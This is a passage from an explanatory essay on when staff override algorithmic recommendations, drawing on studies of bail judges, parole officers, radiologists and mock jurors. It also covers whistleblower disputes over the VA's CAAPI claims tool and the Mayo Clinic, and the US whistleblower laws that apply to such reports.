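Workers most clearly corrected scores that were too low, and they needed nobody's approval to send an investigator to a low-scoring family. When scores were too high, a clear difference appeared only in the top band.

### Bail judges and the case for limiting overrides

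*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did much worse. The city's software scores each defendant's risk of missing court and risk of a new arrest by adding up points for factors such as previous convictions, pending charges and age at arrest. It recommends detention when the new-arrest score is at its highest. Judges may override the software for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases, including over half of those in which it recommended detention.

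A lenient judge will see more missed hearings and new arrests than a strict one simply because more of her defendants are free. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with what the software would have achieved by releasing the same share of people. Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released, but the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants who came before more lenient judges.

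The sample covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the software, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The 2023 text was a working paper without peer review, but Angelova and colleagues report the same shares of judges in the abstract on the Review of Economic Studies' website.

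These results strongly support limiting overrides. The typical override did harm, and a court administrator could not easily have told which judges to trust. Skilled and unskilled judges had similar years of experience, so an employer that gave discretion only to senior staff would probably not have chosen the right people. Both groups also overrode the software about equally often, on defendants who looked alike on paper. The skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, which was the one notable difference in their backgrounds.

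The less skilled judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for serious violence while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants in other cases. In a survey, they attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race. Similarly, *Man and machine*, a 2026 review of research on AI and judges, cites work by Stevenson and Doleac in which a defendant's age, race, marital status and employment predicted when judges departed from sentencing advice. An employer can reasonably argue that a claimant's outcome should not depend on which employee opens her file, and that it can correct a bad formula once for everyone but has to find bad overrides one by one.

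Bail judges are an unusual workforce, but Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings in other fields. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that hiring managers who overrode recommendations often made worse hires. Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from the guidelines for a common heart-rhythm disorder could not be justified by measurable differences in how patients responded to treatment. People can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, published in 2026, cites a trial in which access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone.

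The argument depends on the quality of the software, though. The city had tested its tool on local defendants and updated it several times, and the law gave judges one measurable aim. An employer cannot rely on that result if its tool is untested or predicts something other than what matters to the patient. The judges also generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. A case manager who has watched a patient try to climb stairs has more information than those judges had.

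*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports another trial of a pretrial tool, which reached a different conclusion. Researchers randomised which cases came with the tool's recommendations. The recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, but replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model made them less accurate. The trial concerned cash bail and measured accuracy differently, so it does not refute the findings on overrides. Still, an employer can't assume that the software is more accurate than its staff without measuring both.

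### How to tell whether an override was right

Parole decisions in Georgia show how difficult that measurement can be. Software there gives people leaving prison a risk score from 1 to 10 and suggests standard, high or specialised supervision, but officers can choose another level. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores lay near the boundary between two supervision levels. Officers overrode the suggestion for about a quarter of them.

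Within three years, police had arrested 55% of the people whom officers moved to stricter supervision and 62% of those for whom officers followed the software. These groups differed in other ways, so Assamidanov and Powell used the random assignment of officers to estimate the effect of the overrides. They concluded that stricter overrides reduced reoffending and lenient ones had no significant effect. But closer supervision might reduce reoffending for almost anyone, so the first result doesn't prove that officers chose the right people. The second result is better evidence of good judgement, because officers saved supervision time without measurable harm. Powell works for the department that employs the officers.

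In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial published in 2026, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) in 6.5% of the answers from AMIE, a medical language model. Cardiologists supervising the model usually caught them, and together the cardiologists and the model made fewer errors overall. The 6.5% may leave out hallucinations that the cardiologists missed, since it comes from their own reports.

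*Man and machine* (2026) finds the research on judges mixed as well. It calls the 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic study a small sample, but sees suggestive evidence in the results that the better judges pick out relevant information the software lacks.

The disagreement probably comes partly from differences in the kind of task. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnosis, where a person could in principle check the answer, from predictions about what people will do, where even the best forecaster will often be wrong. Ms Hughes can check whether Mr Dolan walks 200 metres on most days, but not whether he will be back at work in a year. The evidence gives an employer more reason to limit overrides based on a hunch about the future than overrides that correct a wrong fact or supply a missing one, but an adherence target doesn't distinguish between them.

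### Mistakes that employees never notice

An employee can override a wrong output only if she notices that it might be wrong. Automation bias makes her less likely to notice, because it keeps her estimate of p too low.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

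Nobody threatened these radiologists with a performance plan, so fear of a penalty is unlikely to explain much of the drop. Even if an employer made overrides free of risk, some staff would probably still accept bad outputs. But the experiment used a simulated product with an error in almost a third of the later cases, so its percentages do not apply to hospitals.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice increased the probability of an accurate decision by a factor of ten, while wrong advice reduced accuracy below what participants achieved without help. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, told AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, that AI mistakes can lead radiologists to get cases wrong that they had got right alone. Software that is usually correct may improve a hospital's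 overall results and still leave particular patients worse off.

### Whom mock jurors blame

Experiments with mock jurors offer the most direct evidence on F and O, at least for doctors who face a malpractice claim. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited a representative sample of American adults in March 2020. Each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a much higher, non-standard one, and her doctor either followed the advice or rejected it and gave the other dose. The patient came to harm in every version.

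Tobia and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the decision, with higher ratings implying less liability. They excluded about a third of the 2,060 people who finished, mostly for failing comprehension checks, but the results held with those people included.

Several of the same researchers repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, instead of lay juries. The average ratings were:

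| What the doctor did | US adults, Tobia and colleagues | US adults, Tacconelli and colleagues | German physicians, Tacconelli and colleagues | German adults, Tacconelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Accepted advice to give the non-standard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejected advice to give the non-standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
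| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The journal prints the German physicians' second figure as 60.07, an obvious slip for 6.07.

In all four groups, the doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose received the lowest rating. That doctor had gone against both the AI and normal practice, so the low rating could reflect either. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the two. In the 2020 sample, doctors scored 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose they gave than if it had advised against it, whether the dose was standard or non-standard. Giving the standard dose added only 0.68 points, so agreeing with the AI affected ratings more than following normal practice.

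By 2023, agreeing with the AI raised American participants' ratings of a doctor's decision by only 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier effect. Changes in the question's wording and greater familiarity with AI may each explain some of the drop. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, the 2023–24 participants rated accepting and rejecting it about equally. Refusing unusual advice therefore doesn't seem to add much legal risk for a doctor, which is some reassurance for staff who want to override a strange recommendation.

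Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of mistake, a radiologist missing something on a scan. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed chest abnormality. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions, which varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI made errors.

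In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had not. If F is 50, O is 75 and an override has no other downside, the threshold in the model is 0.6. The radiologist still has a reason to follow the AI when in doubt, but a much weaker one than under the invented penalties of 2 and 10.

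Some of the extra blame may be justified. If software found the bleed, it was probably visible on the scan, and a juror can reasonably conclude that a careful radiologist would have seen it. Similarly, the doctor's choice in the cancer experiments always ended badly, which made the rejected advice look better in hindsight. Participants may therefore have been penalising poor judgement as well as disagreement with a machine.

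When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its all-clear results were wrong cut the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right unless they are told its error rate.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, a 2026 follow-up with 282 participants, again used a case in which the radiologist missed a brain bleed. About 75% of mock jurors found fault when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when there had been two readings, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. A second reading therefore seems to lower O, though it takes time and so raises r. A hospital could pay for that time, but a radiologist with a long queue may not have it. AJMC notes that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would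 help when the AI also misses the problem.

None of these participants sat through a trial, heard opposing experts or deliberated with other jurors, and most real malpractice claims settle before they reach a jury. A doctor's actual risk also depends on how often each choice harms someone, which the experiments fixed in advance. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is extremely confident that standard advice will hurt her patient should reject it despite the legal incentive. The experiments concern doctors and malpractice, so they cannot provide values of F and O for a caseworker or a nurse whose main worry is her next performance review.

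### Penalties outside the laboratory

Studies of working officials suggest that a recommendation can change behaviour by changing who will take the blame. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not others. For borderline defendants, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. McKay's account of the research, *Who decides?* (2025), explains that judges changed their decisions even though the software's risk prediction had not changed. Better information about the defendant therefore can't explain the effect.

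One version of Albright's paper says the results are consistent with recommendations making mistakes less damaging to judges "by reducing their liability". In the model's terms, the recommendation lowers F, because a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the software advised it. Another version says more cautiously that recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions. Judges might also have treated the recommendation as a statement of what the court expected, which would produce the same figures.

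In this case, a lower F led to more releases, but elections seem to push judges towards detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges in competitive partisan elections became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of missed hearings and new arrests hardly changed. Wrongly overriding a recommendation to detain is much easier to expose than wrongly following one, because newspapers may report that a judge released someone dangerous, but nobody can show that a detained defendant would have behaved well. The rise may not be specific to software, since judges facing voters might have become stricter without any recommendation.

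US immigration officers kept following their software even after its advice changed sharply. In June 2017, the risk tool they used in detention decisions stopped recommending release. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, although the tool now made that recommendation much more often. Supervisors responded to the few extra disagreements by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release. An officer who favored release now had to disagree with the tool more often and was less likely to succeed.

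## What happens to employees who report that a system is wrong

If Ms Hughes reports that the scoring itself is wrong, rather than just overriding one score, she also calls into question the people who chose the software and the savings they promised. Two American disputes show what can follow. A specialist at a federal agency measured a machine-learning tool and concluded that it delayed the claims it should have sped up. A research director at a large hospital system says she lost her job after complaining about how it tested and introduced AI. Both lost their posts, but no court has found that either employer retaliated.

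### The claims tool at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays monthly compensation to veterans whose service injured them or made an existing condition worse. Veterans submit more than 1.5 million claims a year for disability compensation and pensions, according to Presidential Innovation Fellows' *VA using machine learning to deliver veterans benefits faster*. In 2021, they waited more than 100 days on average for a disability decision. Babatunde Oguntade joined the VA in October 2020 to help shorten that wait, as a fellow in Presidential Innovation Fellows, a government programme that places technical specialists in federal agencies.

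An earlier fellow, Nelson Colon Vargas, had already helped to build a tool called CAAPI (Claims Attributes Application Programming Interface). It automatically translated veterans' own descriptions of their conditions into the VA's classifications, which a claim needs before it can go to the right staff. The General Services Administration (GSA) gives an example from what seems to be the same tool under an earlier name, in which the software classifies a veteran's phrase "ringing in my ears" as hearing loss.

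Santiago (2026) reports in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* that CAAPI was pitched as a way to cut decision times by three to five days and save $1.5 million in direct labour costs. Oguntade tested it and concluded that its predictions were wrong. In March 2021, he told his supervisor that the claimed gains did not match his data. He then analysed 716,000 claims and found that CAAPI slowed processing by five days on average, and by nine weeks for complicated submissions.

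### What his figures showed

Oguntade published some of his results, with the VA's approval, in a blog post called *Developing a Data-Driven Roadmap* (2021). It compared claims registered by CAAPI and a companion program to claims that staff registered by other means, between January 2020 and January 2021. The software registered claims slightly faster, in 3.59 days instead of 3.77. But its claims took an average of 88.2 days from arrival to closure, compared with 83 for the others. The delay arose after registration. Staff were still adding or removing medical conditions 62 days into the software's claims, a week later than for the others.

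The gap of 5.2 days is almost certainly not due to chance, because the number of claims is so large. Individual claims vary a great deal, with a standard deviation of about 72 days, but even if CAAPI had registered only 10,000 of the 716,000 claims, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.7 days, and the gap is seven times that. It is harder to rule out a difference between the two groups of claims, because the data came from working records and not an experiment. The claims CAAPI registered did list fewer conditions, nine on average compared with 11, but that should have made them quicker.

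The post also gives a reason to doubt the original promise. Oguntade estimated that each day saved at registration shortens the whole process by 0.7 days. Since registration by hand took 3.8 days, doing it instantly would save about 2.6 days, less than the low end of the promised range. The tool's promoters may have been comparing it with earlier years, when registration took weeks, or counting on savings at later stages.

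Oguntade was gentler about CAAPI in his public post than in his later appeal. The post attributes the delay to "possible operational inefficiencies" and says the next version may be faster. It also doesn't show that the software made more mistakes than people. Staff later removed about 16% of the conditions entered, whichever method was used, although this measure would miss wrong entries that nobody removed. The VA could use these passages to argue that he had described a disappointing tool, not a scandal. But an employee who needs his agency's approval to publish has good reason to be polite, and by his account he had already been blunter with his supervisor.

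### The relaunch and his removal

Santiago dates the post to April 2021, but the government website that carries it gives 14 June. An earlier version may have appeared elsewhere. If the June date is right, Oguntade published his criticism only about three weeks before he lost his job.

The VA relaunched CAAPI in a new version and used it on live claims. Santiago said the VA had not changed the classifier, the part that makes the predictions. According to the post, the new version would also attach routing labels to each claim at the start, so the VA may have improved other parts of the tool without changing the one that Oguntade said was wrong. In May, he took his concerns to the chief technology officer.

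The VA then withdrew the tool because its model "likely does not reduce Veteran benefit decision wait times". The chief technology officer had recommended ending Oguntade's contract one day earlier. The VA removed him on 7 July 2021, with a performance rating of "Fully Successful". Santiago does not give the exact date of the withdrawal, but the recommendation almost certainly did not come after the removal, so the VA must have withdrawn the tool by 8 July.

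In its stated reason, the VA concedes that the tool probably saved no time, but not that it caused delays. That supports Oguntade's main warning, that the promised savings weren't real. The order of events could mean that the chief technology officer wanted to be rid of a critic whom the agency was about to prove right, or that he or she had decided the project was over and its fellow was no longer needed. The evidence against the second explanation is that Oguntade's brief was to reduce waiting times, which were still long, and that his post describes work already under way on different software that would go straight from a veteran's application to a decision.

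### What the Federal Circuit decided

Oguntade appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears federal employees' challenges to firings and other treatment at work. The board dismissed his appeal for lack of jurisdiction. On 22 September 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed that decision. It held that his allegations of gross mismanagement were "detailed and facially well-supported", which was enough for the appeal to go ahead. Given how many claims the VA handles, the judges thought it plausible that running an unmodified tool on them was an error serious enough to be beyond reasonable debate.

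A concurring opinion warned against treating the decision as a reason not to try new ways of clearing the VA's backlog. The concern is fair, because an agency that tries new software will sometimes buy or build a bad tool, and officials who fear being accused of gross mismanagement may stop trying. But Oguntade's complaint was about putting the tool back into use after he had reported that it didn't work. The same opinion said the agency "appears to have been unresponsive to reasonable attempts" to raise concerns.

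Lyskawa (2026), in *Fed. Circ. Revives VA Fellow's AI Whistleblower Claim*, accurately reports that the Federal Circuit revived Oguntade's challenge. The opposing party in *Oguntade v. MSPB* was the board, and the question was whether it should have heard his case. The court did not decide why he lost his job. The VA can still argue that it had other reasons, and Oguntade can now have those reasons examined, more than five years after his removal.

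### The Mayo Clinic complaint

Traci Tamiko Eto joined the Mayo Clinic, a hospital system based in Rochester, Minnesota, as director of research operations in December 2023. She sued it in federal court on 6 July 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Former Mayo Clinic research director sues system over alleged retaliation* lists claims under the False Claims Act (which concerns fraud against the government), the Americans with Disabilities Act, and the Family and Medical Leave Act. Almost all the public details come from her complaint, and no court has ruled on whether any of them are true.

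Eto says that Mayo hired her partly to make its research comply with federal standards for AI. *AI expert alleges Mayo Clinic fired her over compliance complaints* (Romero, 2026) reports that she oversaw 36 employees and three managers. She alleges that over 18 months she repeatedly raised concerns about patient privacy, research data and the institutional review board, the committee that vets studies involving people. In her account, her supervisor and the board's senior chair pushed to skip or rush its review of several projects. MedCity News (2026) reported that one alleged bypass involved a study of Mayo's digital assistant.

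The most serious claims are about patients. Eto alleges that Mayo put unapproved software into live clinical work and concealed a 67% error rate in an AI assistant, according to DHInsights' *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Mayo Clinic’s AI puts patient data, safety at risk* (2026). Romero's account of the complaint adds that a study team allegedly deleted unfavourable results to hide the figure, and that ten whistleblower reports raised similar concerns about the same project. Those reports may be the easiest part of the case to check, since Mayo should have dated copies if they exist. The 67% figure is harder to interpret without knowing what counted as an error, which could be anything from a misfiled appointment to a potentially fatal drug dose.

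Eto says that when she pressed a senior leader to fix one problem, he answered that he was unwilling to spend "political capital" on it. She also says she was told that a colleague had "Commander's intent", a military phrase for a leader's overall aim, and shouldn't have to justify bypassing full review.

In February 2025, by her account, she reported her concerns to Mayo's legal department. She alleges that within days one of her subordinates replaced her in leadership meetings, and that an engineering director warned her that senior leaders had given "marching orders" to get rid of her. In March, she says, Mayo gave her a $7,000 raise, to about $166,000, and a note that called her a "valuable partner". A few weeks later, someone allegedly told her to resign or face consequences in her personnel file. She then received a corrective plan which, she claims, reused events from a year earlier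 and identified no specific failing. The reason given was that she was a poor "cultural fit".

The raise complicates both sides' accounts. If senior leaders had ordered her removal in February, it is odd that Mayo increased her pay by more than 4% the next month, though managers may have decided on the raise earlier. Mayo would have to explain how a valuable partner became a poor fit within weeks.

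Eto says her health then declined and Mayo refused her medical leave until she hired a lawyer. According to the complaint, Mayo eliminated her job while she was on leave, in a layoff that affected nobody else. She says she applied for 15 other positions at Mayo, got one interview, and lost her employment on 1 December 2025. She also alleges that Mayo keeps a "ghost file" system that marks employees who raise compliance concerns as ineligible for rehire in outside databases they cannot see. If so, raising a concern could also hurt an employee's later job applications.

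Mayo has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Paubox's *Mayo Clinic sued over AI privacy concerns*, which cites Rochester's local newspaper, the Post Bulletin. Such a motion usually argues that a complaint would fail in law even if its facts were true, so Mayo may not have to give its own version of events yet. Eto's lawyer, Artur Davis, told MPR News that the case is significant because hospitals like Mayo hold such intimate patient data (*Lawsuit alleges Mayo Clinic cuts corners with AI*, 2026). That explains why people might care about the outcome, but it isn't evidence that Eto is right.

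### When the employer investigates the objector

An employer that receives a complaint has to find out whether it is true, and in doing so may end up investigating the person who made it. This happened in disputes at the VA and Mayo that did not concern AI.

Ms Craddock worked in a nuclear medicine unit at the VA. A memo accused her of "disruptive behavior" and asked managers to remove her from the unit's stress lab immediately, according to the Federal Circuit's *Craddock v. DVA* (2026). On 2 May 2023, the VA moved her to cardiology outpatient services pending an investigation. The next day, she complained to the VA's inspector general and its office of whistleblower protection. In response, the VA opened a formal investigation, in which a board interviewed her and collected her evidence. The board's report in September upheld claims in the memo.

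The memo and Craddock's transfer both came before her complaints in May, so neither can have been retaliation for them. The investigating board found against her in September, and its members might have resented her complaints or might simply have believed her accusers.

An employee who can show that an investigation was flawed does not necessarily get her job back. In May 2026, the Federal Circuit ruled against a former VA programme manager who had alleged whistleblower reprisal and mistakes in the investigation behind his discipline. According to FedManager's *Federal Circuit*, the judges held that such mistakes are not a defence on their own, although mistakes in the disciplinary process can be. *Fed. Circ. Backs Firing Of VA Worker Who Claimed Retaliation* (Elletson, 2026) describes what appears to be the same case, in which the court found that the board had properly weighed claims that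 he harassed his colleagues. This makes the investigation risky for an employee who objects. If investigators speak mainly to her critics, she can dispute the findings later, but by then the record will contain mostly her critics' evidence.

Mayo had already faced a retaliation suit from Dr Joyner, an anaesthesiologist who had criticised the government's response to COVID-19. Mayo told The Hospitalist that it had hired an outside attorney, now a federal judge, to investigate concerns Joyner had raised. The attorney found no retaliation, but did find that Joyner had a habit of making inflammatory allegations based almost entirely on speculation. Mayo separately suspended him for a week without pay. Joyner attributed the suspension to his public comments, while Mayo said he had been rude and disrespectful.

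A jury rejected Joyner's lawsuit, Fox News reported. The attorney's report alone would have been weak evidence because Mayo had chosen its author, but the jury had no such connection to Mayo. The verdict shows that an employer can discipline someone who has publicly criticised authority and still persuade a jury that it did not retaliate. It doesn't establish whether Eto's claims are true, because they concern different managers and events.

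In her complaint, Eto says she told the human resources department that her corrective plan was a reprisal. The department concluded that the plan did not violate company policy, and she alleges that it barely investigated. Even a careful review of policy compliance could miss retaliation, because a manager who wants to punish someone can still use the right form, give the required notice and obtain the right signatures.

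### Retaliation or an innocent reason

Events unfolded in a similar order in Oguntade's case and Eto's complaint. Each employee raised a problem with people close to the work, then took it higher, to the chief technology officer or the legal department. The job then ended through an ordinary administrative step, the end of a contract for him and a layoff for her. Only Eto describes being excluded from meetings and put on a corrective plan. The cases are similar partly because of which cases become public, since an employee whose manager welcomed the report and fixed the software would have nothing to sue over.

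Employers can offer several innocent explanations for such a sequence. The most familiar is poor performance, which looks weak in Oguntade's case because the VA rated him "Fully Successful". Eto's raise and thank-you note would also help her rebut it, if she can produce them. But an employee's real shortcomings can be connected with her objections, as Amber Lynch's late records at naviHealth may have been.

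Conduct is harder to judge. An employee may be right about the software and also unbearable to work with, and her managers are entitled to act on her behavior. But words such as "disruptive" and "poor fit" can describe someone who shouts at colleagues or someone who keeps asking why a study skipped its review. It helps to check whether the employer can point to a dated, witnessed incident that would still be a problem if the employee had never raised her concern. According to Eto, the corrective plan listed no specific failing, though Mayo may say otherwise when it gives its version.

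The work may also have ended. Agencies close projects and hospitals cut posts, sometimes one at a time. Eto's layoff could be genuine if Mayo needed fewer managers and so spread Eto's duties among the others, but it would look like a pretext if Mayo soon gave the same duties to someone new.

Finally, an employee who expects to be disciplined may complain in the hope that the law will protect her. The dates in Craddock's case are consistent with this motive. The dates make it less likely in Oguntade's case, because he first warned his supervisor roughly four months before his removal, and nothing in the public account suggests that his job was at risk then. Eto likewise says that she raised concerns long before anyone mentioned a corrective plan.

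A removal soon after a complaint is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems, though it is probably the evidence people find most persuasive. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of retaliatory removals happen within three months of a complaint, and so do 30% of the removals that follow a complaint but are made for other reasons. Someone who initially thinks the chance of retaliation is one in three should raise it to about 54% on learning that the removal came within three months. Suppose also that the employee had a satisfactory rating, and that such ratings are twice as common among employees removed in retaliation as among those removed for other reasons. If the rating and the timing are independent pieces of evidence, the chance rises to 70%. A judge would still want to know who made the decision, what they knew about the complaint and how they had treated similar staff who had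 not complained.

### How common retaliation is

There seems to be no reliable figure for how often employers punish staff who report faulty software, and counting lawsuits would not produce one. In another invented example, 1,000 employees report that a system is wrong. Their employers retaliate against 50 of them, discipline another 50 for unrelated reasons, and take no action against the other 900. If 20 people from the first group sue and five from the second, 80% of the lawsuits involve real retaliation, although it happened to only 5% of those who spoke up. Counting only the 20 justified lawsuits would understate retaliation, because it would miss the 30 people who suffered it but didn't sue.

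Those who sue also differ from those who don't. Eto earned about $166,000 a year, so she has a lot of lost pay to claim. For a caseworker on a quarter of that salary, a lawyer might cost more than she could win. Eto and Oguntade were specialists whose jobs included checking how well things worked, and Oguntade had data on hundreds of thousands of claims. Ms Hughes has only a physiotherapist's letter and her own impression of the refusals she sees. If her manager gave her worse shifts after she complained, she would probably put up with it or find another job, and no court would have a record.

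Outcomes are also hard to count. Bloomberg Law's *Rochester Medical Center, Pathologist End Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) reports a suit, not about AI, in which pathologist Rupal Mehta alleged that the University of Rochester Medical Center fired her for drawing attention to fraud involving a federal grant. In May 2026, the two sides agreed to end the case and a judge signed the agreement, so a tally of verdicts would show no win for either side. Any count made before September 2026 would have listed Oguntade's appeal as a dismissal, even though nobody had examined the reasons for his removal.

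Total appeals to the MSPB can also mislead about retaliation. The board's *Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026) records a significant increase in appeals, particularly over reductions in force and the firing of probationary staff. That increase reflects cuts to the federal workforce and does not mean that agencies were punishing more whistleblowers.

Surveys can reach people who never sue, but the recent surveys of American nurses didn't measure retaliation. Black Book Research, for example, asked whether nurses felt safe overriding AI. The low share who did is evidence of fear, which can stop people from speaking up even in a hospital that has never disciplined anyone for it. It doesn't show how many nurses had suffered for an override, let alone for a report. Employees could be asked directly whether they have faced retaliation, but they don't always know why they were treated as they were.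 A nurse may blame her report for a poor review that she would have received anyway, or never learn that she was denied a promotion because of it.

A large employer or a regulator with access to personnel files could get closer to an answer by matching each person who reported a fault in a given year with a colleague in the same job, with the same previous rating, who reported nothing. It could then count how many in each group lost their jobs over the next 18 months. If 12% of those who reported faults lost their jobs, compared with 5% of their matches, retaliation would be a plausible explanation for much of the difference. However, people who report faults may differ from their colleagues in ways that a rating doesn't capture, and the comparison would miss milder punishments such as bad shifts and exclusion from meetings.

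## What whistleblower law protects and what it leaves out

Whistleblower laws forbid retaliation only for protected disclosures, which each law defines differently, so an employee can prove that her employer punished her for criticising its software and still lose in court. Legislators wrote most of these laws with fraud, pollution or unsafe machinery in mind, and an employee who doubts an automated output has to fit her complaint into categories not designed for it.

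### The test for US federal employees

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most civilian employees of the US government. To rely on it, an employee must have disclosed information that she reasonably believed showed at least one of these:

- a violation of a law, rule or regulation
- gross mismanagement
- a gross waste of funds
- an abuse of authority
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

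An employee who is mistaken is still protected if a disinterested observer who knew what she knew could have come to the same conclusion.

Many complaints fail at this point. Mary Agnes Craddock, the VA nurse practitioner whose colleagues had accused her of disruptive behaviour, represented herself and made more than 50 allegations about her disclosures and the VA's reprisals. An administrative judge at the MSPB accepted only two of her complaints as possible whistleblowing, one about alleged delays of 30 days or more in scheduling patients and one about alleged retaliation for raising those delays. The judge excluded her report that a technologist had "slammed" a syringe box onto her desk, and an email about errors in paperwork. The Federal Circuit agreed that the act covers only "disclosures of significance". Craddock argued on appeal that several of her reports concerned breaches of radioactive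 waste rules, but the court would not consider this argument because she had not made it to the board. An employee who reports faulty software should therefore name the rule it breaks as early as she can.

If the software breaks no particular rule, the best-fitting category is probably gross mismanagement, which the board defines as a management action or inaction that creates a substantial risk of significant harm to the agency's ability to carry out its mission. The standard is stricter when an employee challenges a lawful policy. The Federal Circuit held in *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004) that the agency's error must then be so serious that reasonable people could not debate it. A memo arguing that Mr Dolan's form should include questions about bad days as well as good ones would fall well short of that standard. The complaint in the VA claims-tool case came much closer,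 as would a memo showing that managers kept the form after an appeal body had overturned 800 of 1,000 refusals.

The employee must then show that her disclosure was a contributing factor in a personnel action, such as a dismissal, a transfer or a significant change in her working conditions. It need not have been the main reason. Under the statute, she can show this by proving only that the official who acted against her knew about the disclosure and acted soon enough afterwards for a reasonable person to see a connection. The board has accepted gaps of one to two years. That is generous, because timing is weak evidence of motive, but meeting this test only requires the agency to justify its action.

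Opening an investigation does not usually count as a personnel action, so the judge excluded the VA's investigation of Craddock. The judge also excluded her initial transfer because it came before her complaints.

Once the employee has shown that the disclosure was a contributing factor in the agency's action, the agency has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. This standard is stricter than the usual one in civil cases, where the more likely account wins. If a judge thought it 60% likely that the VA would have transferred a nurse regardless of her complaint, the VA would win under the usual standard but probably lose under this one. The board considers the strength of the agency's evidence, any motive its officials had to retaliate, and how the agency treats similar employees who are not whistleblowers.

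The VA met this standard in Craddock's case. A human resources specialist swore that the agency routinely separates an accused harasser from the accusers, and its investigation had upheld complaints from five of Craddock's subordinates. The judge also found that the officials who decided to move her out of the lab did not know about her protected complaints at the time. That finding fits the first transfer better than the later decisions to extend it and make it permanent. The VA offered no comparison with similar employees, because Craddock was the only nurse in the lab. Specialists who test software are also often the only people in their posts, so a comparison may be impossible for them too.

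A separate provision protects a federal employee who refuses to obey an order that would require her to violate a law, rule or regulation. Before Congress amended it in 2017, the provision covered only orders to break a statute. A caseworker whose manager told her to send out refusals without opening the medical evidence could rely on it if a regulation required the agency to consider that evidence. It would not protect her for rejecting a score only because she thought it too low. Refusing is also riskier than reporting because the provision does not mention reasonable belief, so she may have no protection if she has misread the regulation.

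### Private employees in the United States

The United States has no single whistleblower law for private employees. More than 60 federal statutes protect some of them, according to Townhall's *Let Whistleblowers Whistle* (2026), an opinion column, and Congress passed many of these only after major scandals. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, followed the collapse of Enron and covers reports of fraud at publicly traded companies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) argues that these laws protect only reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, which most warnings about AI safety do not involve.

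The False Claims Act forbids retaliation against people who try to stop fraud on the federal government. Staff in hospitals and insurance companies may be able to use it, as Traci Tamiko Eto has done against Mayo. For example, a case manager at a Medicare insurer might report that her employer tells the government a physician reads every file, when managers know that many go unread. She would have an argument under the act because her report concerns a false statement connected with federal money. She probably wouldn't have one if she reported only that a 1% adherence target is cruel to patients.

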